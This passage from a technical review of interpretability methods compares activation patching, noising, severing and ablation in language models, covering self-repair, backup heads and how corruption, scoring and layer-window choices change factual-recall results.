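The interaction is therefore zero if the corruption leaves either the module or its bypass unchanged, or if the later layers just add their effects. It can be large only if the two changes and the curvature are together large enough. The metric is part of Ψ, so when the metric is probability, Ψ includes the curvature of both the network and the S-shaped function that converts logits to probabilities.

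Two checks support this account. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six heads in GPT-2 Small from their clean to their corrupted values, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. They also tested 129 small transformers that the Tracr compiler had built from programs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so later operations rarely combine a module's output with its bypass. In 99 of the 129, every interaction was below 0.00001. Researchers often use such compiled models to evaluate circuit-finding methods, so a method could pass that evaluation without being tested on any substantial interaction.

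### How far the two rankings can part

Researchers often rank components by these effects, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings that noising and restoration give to all the attention heads in a model. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

In indirect object identification, the model reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary". In Greater-Than, it reads that an event lasted from one year to another and must complete the second year so that it is later than the first.

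| Task | Corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Singular word becomes plural, or the reverse | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification | The names change places | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
| Indirect object identification | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object identification | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
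| Greater-Than | Last two digits of the first year become 01 | GPT-2 Small | 0.513 |
| Greater-Than | Last two digits of the first year become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

A test of gender bias fell in between, at 0.603. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the pattern by how similar the clean and corrupted prompts are. The two rows for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small support this explanation well, because only the corruption differs. The proposition depends on how far the activations move, and counting the changed words is a poor guide to that, since the Greater-Than corruption replaces just two digits.

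A low rank correlation may also overstate the disagreement. If most heads have effects close to zero, tiny differences can reorder them. Individual heads show more clearly that the disagreement is real. In GPT-2 Small, with new names as the corruption and the difference between logits as the measure, three heads gave these averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts:

| Head | Restoration effect | Noising effect | INT |
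|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

The head in layer 9 copies the right name to the end of the prompt. It ranks first of 144 heads under restoration but twelfth under noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues associate this pattern with backup heads.

The head in layer 5 helps detect that a name occurs twice. It ranks second under noising but seems almost useless under restoration. This makes sense because the corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary", so later heads have no "Mary" to copy even when they receive a clean signal about which name was repeated.

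The head in layer 10 pushes the output toward the wrong name, and it does somewhat less harm in the clean run. Its interaction is positive, like that of the head in layer 5, but this is not an AND circuit. The sign of INT therefore narrows down how a module relates to the rest of the model, but is not enough to identify the relationship.

Averages can also hide interactions that differ between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task, the standard deviation of the restoration effect across prompts exceeded the size of its mean. If INT is positive for some prompts and negative for others, its average can be near zero even though the two experiments disagree on most prompts.

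Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise researchers to report INT instead of trying to eliminate it. They follow *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which made the same case in medicine, where statisticians often treat the term as a nuisance.

### Severing includes an interaction as well

The gap from severing is a noising effect, even though severing starts from a corrupted run. Freezing the MLPs puts corrupted MLP outputs into a run where the state has already been restored, so the restored run takes the place of the clean one.

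The earlier illustration of severing supplies three of the four runs. The missing fourth run would take the MLP outputs from the run with the restored state and insert them into the corrupted run, leaving the state itself corrupted. Suppose that this gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.25:

| | MLPs respond to the restored state | MLPs at their corrupted values |
|---|---|---|
| **State restored** | 0.60 | 0.15 |
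| **State corrupted** | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The gap under severing is 0.45. Inserting the helpful MLP outputs alone gains only 0.15, and the other 0.30 comes from the interaction between those outputs and the clean state. Both measurements are correct, but the MLPs' measured effect is much larger under severing than under restoration when later modules need both the clean state and the MLP outputs.

The interaction could well have the opposite sign for attention. A clean attention output may help a lot in the corrupted run but add little to a restored state that already contains the name, as in an OR circuit. This would produce the disagreement in Qwen-2.5, though the toy chain produces the same disagreement without any interaction.

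The usual way of restoring MLP outputs is close to the missing fourth run, but it takes the outputs from the fully clean run, where the earlier tokens of the name are also clean. Subtracting a published restoration effect from a published severing gap therefore doesn't give INT.

### What carries over to factual recall

INT is defined for any module, prompt and metric. The bound also holds for any single module, prompt and metric, provided that Ψ is smooth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that it is smooth for the standard components of a transformer. Restoring ten layers together also involves interactions among the restored modules, which the next section covers.

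The rank correlations do not carry over to studies of factual recall. They describe attention heads in tasks that do not require the model to recall a fact about a named subject, whereas those studies usually patch whole attention and MLP outputs at one token.

The noise in those studies moves the subject's embeddings by several standard deviations, so both the module and its bypass probably change a great deal. Such changes allow a large interaction but do not guarantee one, because the bound is only an upper limit. Knockout and restoration rank Dream's MLP layers very similarly, which is a reason not to assume that factual recall must resemble Greater-Than. However, two rankings can agree even when the effects differ in size.

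Measuring INT requires the same replacement values and the same score in both experiments, so the contrast in LLaMA-3.2-3B does not measure it either.

For early attention in Qwen-2.5, Choe and colleagues already have three of the four runs (clean, corrupted, and attention restored). The fourth would put the corrupted attention outputs into the clean run at the last subject token. If this lowered the answer's logit by as much as restoration raised it, the result would fit a simple chain in which later modules depend on attention's output. A larger drop would suggest that attention has to combine with something else that the noise destroys. A much smaller drop would mean that Qwen can largely do without the clean output of early attention as long as the rest of the model is intact.

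## Facts carried by several modules, and modules that compensate for a loss

A model that loses a module may still answer "Seattle" for several reasons. Another module may already supply the same information (a parallel copy), or may begin to supply it only after the loss (a dormant backup). A later module that had been counteracting the lost one may also stop doing so. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls this kind of module a counterweight. Papers often call all three cases "redundancy" or "self-repair", but they affect restoration and noising differently.

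A toy model of each case shows how restoring and severing can disagree. In both models, module A outputs 1 when it is clean and 0 when it is corrupted, B is the other module, and y is the score for the right answer.

- **Parallel copy:** B writes 1 whenever the name is intact, and one copy is enough, so y = max(A, B).
- **Dormant backup:** B writes 1 only if the name is intact and A has written nothing, and y = A + B.
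- **Counterweight:** B always writes −0.7A, and y = A + B.

| | Parallel copy | Dormant backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What B writes in the clean run | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Effect of restoring A in the corrupted run | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Effect of noising A in the clean run | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Effect of noising A with B frozen at its clean output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Restoration and noising cannot distinguish a parallel copy from a dormant backup, because either arrangement behaves like the OR circuit in the previous section. Freezing B can distinguish them, because B still supplies the answer if it is a copy but cannot start supplying it if it is a backup.

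Choe and colleagues attributed the small effect of severing attention in Qwen-2.5 to alternative routes for the information. Routes that can replace severed attention should also be able to replace knocked-out attention. Yet knocking out early attention in Qwen-2.5-1.5B substantially lowered the objects rate, so the alternative routes evidently did not preserve everything that attention contributed, even if the right answer survived.

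### Sufficient copies, none of them necessary

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation depend on different quantities even in a model with no repair at all. In this idealised model, several carriers (directions that modules write into the residual stream) add to a single score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. Let α_i(x) be the activity of carrier i on input x, and β_i the amount that each unit of activity adds to the score. Patching copies the carrier's activity from a donor input x_A into a receiver x_B, and ablation deletes the carrier on the receiver:

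change from patching = β_i [α_i(x_A) − α_i(x_B)]

change from ablation = −β_i α_i(x_B)

The effect of patching depends on how much the carrier's activity differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on how active the carrier is on one of them. A carrier can be very active on both inputs and hardly differ between them, so neither quantity limits the other.

Khemais gives an example that works for any n ≥ 2 carriers. Each carrier has β = 1, an activity of 1 on the donor and an activity of −0.5 on the receiver. The receiver's score is −1. Patching any single carrier adds 1.5 and raises the score to 0.5, so each carrier is sufficient to flip the answer. Ablating any single carrier adds only 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.5 and the answer unchanged, so no single carrier is necessary to maintain it.

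Studies of factual recall usually ablate in the clean run, which corresponds to the donor, but the conclusion still holds there. With two carriers, the donor's score is 2. Deleting one carrier lowers the score to 1, and replacing its value with the receiver's (noising) lowers it to 0.5, so neither changes the answer. But restoration and noising each move the score by 1.5, so they seem to disagree only if the experimenter counts changed answers instead of recording the score.

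The theorem assumes that deleting one carrier leaves the others unchanged. This is often false in a transformer, since removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Khemais measured this effect in small transformers trained on an artificial task. Across 39 ablations, the idealised model's predictions tended to be less accurate when the effect was larger (rank correlation −0.83). The theorem is therefore more reliable for explaining what the two interventions measure than for making predictions about a particular network.

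### Partial contributions are not copies

There is good evidence that several components contribute to an answer in factual recall, but many of them contribute different things. Chughtai and colleagues studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They projected each attention head's output onto the vocabulary to see which logits it raised directly, and split the result by the tokens the head attended to.

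They found four mechanisms at the end of the prompt. Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of the building's attributes, whichever attribute the prompt is about. One such head raised the logit of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt was about his country. Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the logits of many countries, not Italy's in particular. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also raise the logits of many words that fit the relation.

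Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has the highest logit, 4. Without the subject heads it ties with "Spain", and without the relation heads it ties with "Rome". The contributions add up, but the model needs both to rank "Italy" first. Removing either set of heads therefore changes the result, unlike removing one of two complete copies of the fact.

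Experiments that corrupt only the subject would probably miss the relation heads. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest of these heads, performance did not fall on average, which suggests that the heads' output hardly depends on the subject.

The alternative sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found are closer to true redundancy, because any one set is enough to produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues looked at the end of the prompt and counted a fact as known if the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. Their results do not show whether early attention at the subject's name has a substitute.

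### The Hydra effect in factual recall

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers compensate for the loss of an earlier one during factual recall. They tested Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 CounterFact prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

They compared each layer's direct and total effects at the last token. The direct effect is what a layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. To measure the total effect, they replaced that output with outputs from 15 other prompts, recomputed the later layers, and recorded how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the replacement also deprives later layers of useful input.

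Two changes in the later layers accounted for the difference. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Several late MLPs also lowered the logit of the preferred answer less than they normally do. Both changes were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

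Attention supplied more of the response to losses in earlier layers, while MLPs supplied almost all of the response to losses in layer 23. At that layer, a straight-line fit between the lost contribution and the response explained 92 per cent of the variance. Such a close fit suggests that the responding modules normally oppose the layer's contribution and oppose it less in proportion to the loss, rather than acting as a backup that switches on at some point.

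An earlier study of GPT-2 suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be a general explanation.

These results concern the end of the prompt, where the model extracts the answer. Compensation was also much weaker for the earliest layers, where replacing a layer's output did great damage even though the layer's direct effect was close to zero. The Hydra effect is therefore weak evidence that Qwen can easily compensate for losing early attention at the subject's name.

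### Several causes of self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation in ordinary text, removing one attention head at a time. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it varied greatly between tokens. It was usually incomplete, though it sometimes exceeded the loss, so that removing a useful head improved the prediction. They considered it "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

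Normalisation is one identified cause of this compensation. Just before the prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges what remains, including other support for the right answer. This occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M, which have no later attention or MLP module to compensate for their removal.

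They estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. Elsewhere they give a similar figure as a share of self-repair rather than of the direct effect, and they advise treating the estimate as rough.

The other cause is a small set of MLP neurons that counteract a head's contribution, and do so less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the strongest such neuron offset 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest for more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

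### A linear counterweight shrinks both effects equally

Rushing and Nanda illustrate this opposition with a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that adds −0.7x, for a total of 0.3x. If x is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, restoration raises the logit from 0 to 0.3 and noising lowers it from 0.3 to 0. Both experiments measure an effect of the same size, but compensation makes it 70 per cent smaller than the first component's direct effect.

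Restoring and noising can disagree only if the counterweight responds unevenly. Suppose A and another module C each write 1 when clean. The counterweight reads their sum, s, and writes a negative amount. The table gives the resulting score and the effects of restoring or noising A alone.

| What the counterweight writes | Neither clean | One clean | Both clean | Restoration | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
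| −0.7s (linear) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| −0.7 times the part of s above 1 (threshold) | 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| −0.7s up to s = 1, then constant (saturation) | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

If the counterweight has a threshold, it does not respond to the first clean module but counteracts the second, so restoration has the larger effect. If it saturates, it has already reached its limit before the second module is clean and cannot respond further, so noising has the larger effect. The example needs C because a single module, with nothing else changing, moves between the same two states in both experiments.

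Freezing the counterweight produces a different gap, between the frozen and ordinary versions of each experiment. In the original example with one module, if the counterweight stays at −0.7 while the experimenter removes A from the clean run, the score falls from 0.3 to −0.7, a loss of 1. If the counterweight stays at 0 while the experimenter restores A in the corrupted run, the score rises from 0 to 1. Noising and restoration therefore both give 1 when the counterweight is frozen, where the ordinary versions gave 0.3.

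Severing freezes every module of one kind at a token. If some of those modules counteract the restored state, freezing them increases the severed effect and narrows the gap. A gap close to zero could then mean that helpful and opposing modules cancelled out.

However, the compensating modules that McGrath and colleagues found act at the end of the prompt. Severing at the subject's name does not stop them from responding, so if they respond linearly, they shrink the effects measured with and without severing by the same factor. The percentage fall after severing then stays the same, at least in logits. Linear compensation at the end of the prompt therefore cannot explain the disagreement in Qwen-2.5.

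### Are real counterweights linear?

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked each model whether factual statements were true or false, and paired every true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the effect on the verdict (54.9 per cent in Qwen).

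Instead of only deleting the core's signal, they varied it by degrees. If a core neuron has the value a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, then the midpoint is m = [a(x) + a(x′)] / 2 and the contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the neuron to any value v gives a dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 is the clean value, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the partner's value. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. An experimenter who deletes the neuron by setting it to zero may think of this as only removing its signal, but it is a dose of −3, well past the value for the opposite answer.

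At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component r contributed to the verdict. Between −1 and +1, this followed an affine law, which is a straight line that need not pass through zero:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The slope γ_r is negative for a counterweight and positive for a relay, which passes on the core's signal. The intercept own_r is r's contribution at the midpoint. Of 81 later directions (single neurons or similarly small units), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance in the results at +½ and −½, depending on the model.

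Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single cause, an opposition that is already present in the intact model and that deletion only releases. They also report that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for heads.

The measurements strongly support counterweights, but not the claim of a single cause. Ahmad and colleagues mostly replaced a neuron's value with the one from the partner statement. Deletion often shrinks the residual stream, but this replacement need not, so their small figure for normalisation is compatible with a larger one for deleted heads. They also studied one task at one token and selected directions whose weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 applies only to that selection.

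The law also has limits within the task. Responses saturated at doses beyond −1, where large interventions could make restoration and noising disagree. In models with two core neurons, changing both at a low dose produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to changing each alone, so a linear response to one source of the signal does not guarantee that the effects of several sources are additive.

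### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known example of backup comes from indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the task with "John", "Mary" and the bottle of milk. Three name-mover heads copy the right name to the end of the prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong one, initially 2.57 logits, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

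Gong and colleagues prove that testing components one at a time in the intact model cannot always identify a dormant backup, because the backup may have the same activation, gradient and zero ablation effect as a component that does nothing. They therefore removed the name-mover heads first and ranked the other heads by how much their ablation effects grew.

This ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best attribution method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage gave a score of about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but kept the outputs of the heads they had found fixed at their intact-model values, the lead fell sharply, which parallel copies alone would not explain.

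Ahmad and colleagues interpret the same circuit differently. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the affine law, and all seven acted as counterweights. They conclude that the backup is the release of a coupling that was already active.

The two accounts can describe the same head. With an intercept of 0.2 and a slope of −0.2, a head contributes nothing at the clean dose and 0.2 at the midpoint. Gong and colleagues' method would classify it as a dormant backup, while Ahmad and colleagues' would classify it as a counterweight. Measuring the head only with the name movers present and with them removed cannot show whether its contribution changes linearly or switches on abruptly.

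### When the effects of modules do not add up

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a formula for such group effects. Let Y(∅) be the outcome of the clean run and Y(C) the outcome after noising every module in the set C. Their Theorem 4.1 separates the damage into the modules' individual noising effects and the cross-interactions (xINT) of every group T of two or more modules within C:

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ_M [Y(∅) − Y(M)] + Σ_T xINT(T)

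xINT(T) = −Σ_{R⊆T} (−1)^(|T|−|R|) Y(R)

For two modules, this becomes:

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(∅) − Y(A, B)

If either module alone is enough for the answer, the outcomes are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the cross-interaction is +1. If the answer needs both modules, the cross-interaction is −1. The single-module interaction has the opposite signs.

The eight backup heads behaved in several different ways in the pairwise measurements. Three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they act in parallel. The effect of head 2 in layer 10 grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were removed, as expected of a backup. The effect of head 2 in layer 11 changed sign, from −0.36 to +0.24.

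Head 7 in layer 10, which nobody had classified as a backup, changed the most. It normally favours the wrong name, but after the loss of the name movers its effect went from −1.25 to +0.27. If that head were already noised, losing the name movers would do 1.52 logits more damage. Much of the protection in this circuit therefore seems to come from this head ceasing to oppose the correct name and starting to favour it.

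Larger sets can behave even less intuitively. Noising the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 on average, while noising all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Noising just the 118 heads outside the circuit cost 1.44, so their cross-interaction with the circuit was −2.52:

4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67, which matches 3.68 apart from rounding.

The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is removed. They therefore make the loss worse instead of compensating for it. The pattern held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so it was not caused by a few extreme cases.

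The same formula applies to restoring a window of layers if "clean" and "corrupted" are exchanged. Meng and colleagues restored ten MLPs together in GPT-2 XL and measured an effect of 6.6 points. If the MLPs' separate effects added up to 2 points, cross-interactions would account for the other 4.6. The published averages do not give the actual split.

### A search that found no backup

Some behaviours have no backup circuit. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between living and non-living nouns. "The victim was examined by the" needs a person as the next noun, while "The victim was blinded by the" can be followed by an inanimate cause. They searched GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B for the connections that carry this distinction.

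Ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced the preserved effect to less than a tenth in all four models. Ablating other sets of 20 did not do comparable damage. Punzo and colleagues then searched the remaining network again after removing the essential connections and, in a separate test, after removing the whole circuit. Neither search found a strong backup. Because they searched after the removal, the objection that backups can be invisible in an intact model does not apply.

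The search used a gradient-based approximation, so it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components. The removed connections also included some of the earliest ones, especially the link from the input to the first MLP. Removing that link would also have disabled any backup that relied on the same information about the verb.

Early attention at the subject's name could be similarly hard to replace, since later modules depend on it for the name. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that heads which read the preceding token did not seem to benefit from self-repair. These heads function much like the attention that brings "Space" and "Need" to "le".

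## How noise, replacement values and layer windows change the result

Researchers running the same kind of experiment on the same model must still choose how to corrupt the prompt, how to score the answer, how many layers to change at once and what to replace a module's output with. Each of these choices can change how important a module looks. Most direct tests of their effects used GPT-2 models, and only some involved factual recall.

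### Noise or a different subject

Instead of adding noise, an experimenter can swap the subject for a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. They restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent GPT-2 XL layers at the last subject token.

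The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when noise was added to the subject, but the peak was barely visible when the subject was swapped for another, whether the effect was measured by probability or by the difference between two logits. Across several window widths, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped subject.

One likely reason is that a swap leaves a competing fact in the corrupted run. The restored MLP outputs have to outweigh everything the other layers have added about the Colosseum, whereas noise usually leaves no clear competing fact.

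Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts the model's normal workings, because the model never saw such embeddings in training. Their evidence comes from indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, where the name-mover heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. These heads still attended strongly to a single name after a swap, but after noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that largely control the name movers recovered all of the right name's lost lead after a swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 of it after noise.

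Noise does not always give the larger effect. In experiments that patched single MLP layers in GPT-J, swapping the numbers in the prompt gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did on addition and subtraction, but the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication. Because the difference varies with the task, no fixed factor can correct results obtained with noise.

Their factual tests restored only MLPs, so we don't know whether a swap would shrink the attention effect as much. In Meng and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 XL, the MLP peak at the last subject token was about four times the attention peak. If a swap left the attention effect unchanged, a fivefold cut in the MLP effect would make the attention peak higher, while a twofold cut would still leave the MLP peak higher.

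### An optimised constant in place of the subject

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried a third kind of corruption, replacing the embedding of every subject token with a constant vector that carries no information about the particular subject. They trained the constant on 60 per cent of their facts and tested it on the rest, again in GPT-2 XL. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6 per cent in the clean run, 12.3 per cent with noise and 8.7 per cent with the constant. Noise probably leaves the answer more likely because it is added to the original embedding, so some information about the subject survives.

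They measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored attention outputs at the last token of the prompt:

| Attention layers restored | With noise | With the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 30 to 34 together | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Five-layer windows centred on layers 15 to 23, on average | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With the constant, effects were larger in a few places and almost absent elsewhere. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8 per cent when restored alone, much more than any other single layer.

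These three layers act at the end of the prompt, so they do not bear on the dispute over the subject's name, but another result does. Li and Janson restored nine attention layers together at the subject's tokens. With noise as the corruption, the effects were slightly positive from layer 0 to layer 30. With the constant, they were strong specifically in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30. GPT-2 XL is the standard example of a model with an early MLP site, yet changing the corruption produced strong effects for early attention as well. However, this test covered all of the subject's tokens, whereas the usual comparison uses only the last one.

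Training the constant may have inflated the larger values, because Li and Janson chose it so that restoring the component under study would recover as much of the answer as possible. The low values around layers 15 to 23 suggest that this did not inflate the values for every component, and testing on separate facts guards against overfitting. However, the constant still favours restoration in a way that random noise does not.

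### How the score affects the ranking

The choice between probability and logits can change not only the size of an effect but also which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs at every position and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
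|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last subject token had a larger effect than the middle tokens when measured by probability, but a smaller one when measured by logits. An experimenter who looks only at the last token and scores by probability may therefore overstate its importance.

The score could reverse the order of attention and MLPs too, even if both scores agree on every individual fact. Suppose that an experimenter tests two facts:

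| | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Mean gain in probability | Mean gain in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | 0.001 | 0.30 | | |
| Attention restored | 0.010 | 0.35 | 0.030 | 1.23 |
| MLPs restored | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.101 | 0.60 |

Attention helps more with the first fact and the MLPs help more with the second, whether the effect is measured in probability or log probability. But averaged over both facts, the MLPs help more in probability and attention helps more in log probability, because the tenfold rise in the first fact's probability is tiny in absolute terms.

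Scoring by probability can also hide modules that make the right answer less likely. If corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 0.001, as in Hase and colleagues' Space Needle prompt, restoring a harmful module cannot lower it by more than 0.001. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed a known harmful head in GPT-2 Small when they swapped names and scored by probability, but found it when they scored by logits.

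### How many layers to restore together

Many studies restore a window of adjacent layers because single layers have small effects. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring neighbouring MLPs jointly in GPT-2 XL to the sum of their effects when restored one at a time. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect by probability, the peak of the joint effect was 1.40 times the peak of the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer results had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

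Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations for why restoring a window of layers can have a larger effect than restoring its layers one at a time. The layers may jointly do something that none of them can do alone, such as raising the right answer's logit enough to matter. A window also overrides corrupted outputs inside it. If an experimenter restores only layer 15, the MLP in layer 16 still reads a partly corrupted state and may produce a corrupted output, but a window that includes layer 16 replaces that output too. A large joint effect is therefore evidence about the window as a whole. They recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

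The same number of layers also covers very different shares of different models:

| Model | Layers | Five layers | Ten layers | Layers 0 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 10% | 21% | 33% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 18% | 36% | 57% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 31% | 63% | 100% |

A full ten-layer window fits in only seven positions in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and all seven include layers 6 to 9. If only one of those four layers mattered, every full window would still have an effect, and it would be hard to tell from the plot which layer caused it. A window covering the same share of the model as ten layers of GPT-2 XL would be about six layers in Qwen and three in LLaMA.

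Choe and colleagues used five-layer knockout windows in all their models, and in one severing experiment they targeted layers 0 to 15. Those 16 layers are a third of GPT-2 XL but all of LLaMA-3.2-1B, so part of the difference between those models may reflect the share of each one they severed. That share cannot explain the difference between attention and MLPs within one model, because they targeted the same layers for both.

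The width they used for restoration is less clear. They describe restoring a module "at a specific layer", which suggests one layer at a time, but they adapted code from Meng and colleagues, who restored ten layers together. The concentration of Qwen's attention effect in the fourth layer is easier to explain if they restored single layers, because a window spreads each layer's effect over neighbouring values. If only one attention layer near the middle of a 28-layer model had an effect, restoring single layers would give a Gini coefficient of 0.96. With ten-layer windows, the effect would appear in ten values, and the coefficient would fall to 0.64.

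Window width matters most when one kind of module works in a single layer and the other works across several. In the earlier example of one attention module that feeds four MLPs, attention no longer has the larger effect if the experimenter restores all four MLPs together. This could be one reason a study with ten-layer windows found that the main early site in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was in the MLPs.

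A wide window can favour attention too, because it is more likely to include later attention outputs that carry attributes from earlier MLPs.

### Zeros, means and corrupted values

An experimenter who damages a module must also choose what it outputs instead. According to Li and Janson, the replacement deletes information that later layers need and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, replacing an output from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with one from a prompt about the Colosseum deletes "Eiffel Tower" and inserts "Colosseum". Setting the output to zero can also insert false information if the module never normally outputs zero.

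Their optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing low. It replaces a module's output with the constant that harms the model's predictions least on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(model with the module's output set to a, intact model)]

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the constant a*. If zero does more damage, Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing, because a* carries no more information about the prompt than zero does.

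In GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, optimal ablation of the median attention head or MLP did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as substituting its output from a random prompt, and 33.0 per cent as much as substituting its mean output. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from spoofing.

The replacement value also changed the ranking of components. For their reference ranking, Li and Janson replaced component outputs with those from a matched prompt with different names. That ranking's correlation with the rankings from other replacement values was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean outputs, and only 0.590 for zeros.

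In the more recent *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found much closer agreement between zeros and means. They removed whole circuits of attention heads and MLPs from five models of up to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition and multiple-choice science questions. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops with zeros and with means had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.97 when they changed how consistently a component had to appear across examples to count as part of the circuit. For circuits of individual MLP neurons, the main comparison gave lower correlations, 0.86 or 0.80 depending on how they selected the neurons.

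The two results are compatible because removing a large circuit may destroy the same ability whatever values replace it, while the damage from removing one component depends more on the replacement. Accuracy also stays the same when probabilities change but the top-ranked answer does not. The agreement in Li and Subramani makes it less likely that replacing activations with zeros gives completely misleading results for large sets of components, but they did not test recall of a subject's attributes or compare attention with MLPs at one token.

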